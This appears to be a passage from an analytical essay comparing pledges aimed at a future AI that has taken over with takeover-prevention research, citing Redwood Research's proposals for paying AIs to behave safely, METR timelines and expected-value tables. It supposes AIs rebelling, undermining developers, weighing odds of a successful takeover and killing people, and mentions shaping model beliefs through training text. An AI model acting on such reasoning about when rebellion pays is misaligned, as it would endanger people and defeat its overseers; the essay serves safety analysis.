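The remark holds up fairly well even for someone who cares only about people now alive. If an AI that takes over would kill 90 percent of 8 billion people, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point saves 72 million lives on average. If it would kill 25 percent, the same reduction saves 20 million. That makes prevention 3.6 times less valuable, which would rarely be enough to make another career look better.

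Moderate disagreement about whether a simulation-based deal would work doesn't change large decisions. A funder who raises the chance from 1 to 4 percent still has far more reason to fund prevention than the deal. But disagreements about the deal are often larger than that. Estimates of what survivors could offer differ by many powers of ten, and the value of a statement about the deal is proportional to the chance that the statement matters. Someone deciding whether to spend a day writing one has to take that disagreement into account.

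Greenblatt's figures limit what any message could achieve. By these estimates, there is already about a 70 percent chance that a slight reason to keep people alive exists and is enough. Greenblatt thinks a slight reason would fall short about a fifth of the time, so messages that made such a reason certain would raise the chance only to about 80 percent. One more forum comment could account for very little of that 10-point gain. A reward large enough to sway an impatient AI could do more.

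These figures cover deaths from industrial expansion, such as an AI boiling the oceans while it builds factories. Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of the people who would otherwise survive the expansion, and a slight reason for mercy would do little to help them. But Greenblatt notes that some other measures could reduce these deaths without stopping a takeover in the long run, and lists pandemics as one way rogue AIs might kill on a large scale. Defenses against pandemics might therefore help, and they would be useful even if no AI ever rebelled.

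### Alignment research and deals with today's AIs

Alignment research, which tries to give AIs the goals their developers intend, has two large advantages over work on simulation-based deals. If it succeeds, it prevents a takeover and so saves far more than the Earth. Researchers can also train a model, look for faults and try again, although their tests may miss some. Someone who writes a pledge will never learn whether it swayed an AI that took over, so they can't use the result to improve the next pledge.

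Deals with present AI systems are closer to Matolcsi's idea, since they also offer an AI something it wants in return for safe behavior. But in these deals, both sides can communicate, and the AI or an outsider can check whether people keep some of their promises.

Redwood Research describes how developers could satisfy an AI's easily met preferences, such as a desire for high scores. The developers would offer the AI real choices between a guaranteed reward and, for example, a 99 percent chance of the outcome it wanted most among those they could easily provide. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI found the two about equally attractive. During ordinary work, they would then give the AI that reward whenever they didn't catch it undermining them.

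If the AI had no other unintended goals, it would have little reason to rebel unless its chance of success was higher than 99 percent of its confidence that the developers would keep giving it what they promised. With 90 percent confidence, it would need about an 89 percent chance of success. Each promise developers keep can therefore make rebellion less attractive while they are still in charge.

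The author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences. In one of two runs, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with another $5 if it completed its task. The author donated the $55, along with $10 from an earlier experiment. The choice is weak evidence of what the model wants, but somebody could verify the donation.

Anthropic's promise about old models is harder to test. In November 2025, the company committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. An auditor could check that the files are still there. But as Redwood Research points out, developers can't honestly experiment with different offers to an AI that wants permanent storage, because they ultimately either store its weights or don't. Storing the weights would still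 let developers reward an old model later, as Carlsmith suggested.

Some deals could help people prevent a takeover directly. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a reader worried that persuading weaker AIs not to rebel would remove "warning shots", failed rebellions that alert people to the danger. The reply was that an AI could accept payment for compelling evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned. This would have a similar effect without the damage, and people could act on the evidence immediately.

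Redwood Research expects that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity might take over despite these deals, and those are the AIs Matolcsi hopes to influence with simulation-based deals. The two kinds of deal therefore suit different stages, though they compete for the same researchers.

Keeping small promises now could also make the larger one easier to believe. Redwood Research thinks satisfying AIs' preferences would set a cooperative precedent and increase their trust in people. An AI that had taken over could look up how people had treated earlier models. It would probably learn more about what survivors would do from a long record of kept promises than from a forum comment, and a record of broken promises would undermine any pledge. Someone who wants AIs to believe simulation pledges therefore has a reason to work on present-day deals first.

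### If there is little time left

The evaluator METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. These horizons have been doubling within months. For example, a 20-hour horizon that doubled every four months would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, after a year.

If progress this fast could lead to a takeover within about three years, prevention is more urgent. A researcher who spends one of those years on simulation-based deals gives up about a third of the time left to prevent a takeover. A five-year study of acausal trade would finish too late to help, and a two-year campaign for an official endorsement might finish only just in time.

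Short timelines also leave less time for a message to reach an AI. An AI that can search the internet could find a statement posted the day before a takeover, but text meant to shape an AI's habits has to be available when developers collect its training data. Shaping habits may also take a lot of text, since Højmark and colleagues needed thousands of documents to change what a model believed about its grader. Someone who expects a takeover soon therefore has reason to write a short statement promptly, but little reason to begin a long campaign.

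Rapid progress is also a reason to postpone some of the research. If AIs can soon do weeks of skilled work unaided, a study that would take a person a year now might take far less human time later. This argument is most persuasive for questions that survivors could settle anyway, and weaker for decisions about how to train the AIs that would do the research. Also, METR's measurements come largely from software tasks, and an AI could be excellent at those and still reason badly about commitments, as DiGiovanni warned.

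With longer timelines, a study begun now could influence how developers train later systems, and more people would have time to pledge. But alignment research would also have more time to succeed, and people would have more time to build a record of keeping their promises to AIs.

### One day or one year?

The following example uses illustrative inputs to compare a day spent on a statement with a researcher-year of work to prevent a takeover. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a takeover by an AI that would otherwise kill everyone, and a researcher-year of prevention lowers this chance by one in a million. A researcher-year has 250 equally productive working days.

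As in the complacency calculation, *a* is the rise in the chance of mercy and *s* the share of the loss that mercy would prevent. A day spent on the statement does more good than a day of prevention when

0.2 × *a* × *s* > 1/1,000,000 ÷ 250

The same calculation without the division by 250 gives the condition for a whole year of work on deals to do more good than a year of prevention. The table gives the smallest *a* that would justify each choice, depending on how much weight someone puts on saving people now alive.

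| Share of the loss prevented (*s*) | Needed from one day on a statement | Needed from one researcher-year on deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 45 million | 1 in 180,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200 |
| One in a million | 1 in 50 | Impossible |

Suppose a day's work produces a statement that raises the chance of mercy by one in 10 million. For the person in the first row, who cares mostly about people now alive, that day does about 4.5 times as much good as a day of prevention. For the person in the second row, it does half as much good as a day of prevention. If signing somebody else's statement had a tenth of the effect but took one minute of an eight-hour day, both should sign. The people in the last two rows should still spend that minute on their research.

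A year of work on deals would need about 56 times the effect of that statement to satisfy the person in the first row. Writing more statements probably wouldn't achieve this, since each would add less than the one before. Research might, if it found a serious flaw in the offer or a much better version that people could publish in time. If it also showed developers how to protect AIs from hostile offers, some of the year's work would count as prevention.

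The answers depend heavily on how much a researcher-year of prevention achieves. If it lowered the chance of a takeover by one in 100,000, every threshold would be ten times as high, and the day spent on a statement would no longer be worthwhile even in the first row. If it lowered the chance by only one in a billion, every threshold would be a thousand times lower, and a year of work on deals would need to raise the chance of mercy by only one in 180 million in the first row. The comparison also assumes that the time would otherwise go to prevention, which isn't true of a teacher who writes a statement on a free evening.

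The example leaves out harm from complacency or from making AIs more open to hostile offers. In the first row, the statement does as much good as lowering the chance of a takeover by about 2 in 100 million. If those harms raised the chance by more than this, the statement would do more harm than good. No experiment could measure so small an effect in either direction.
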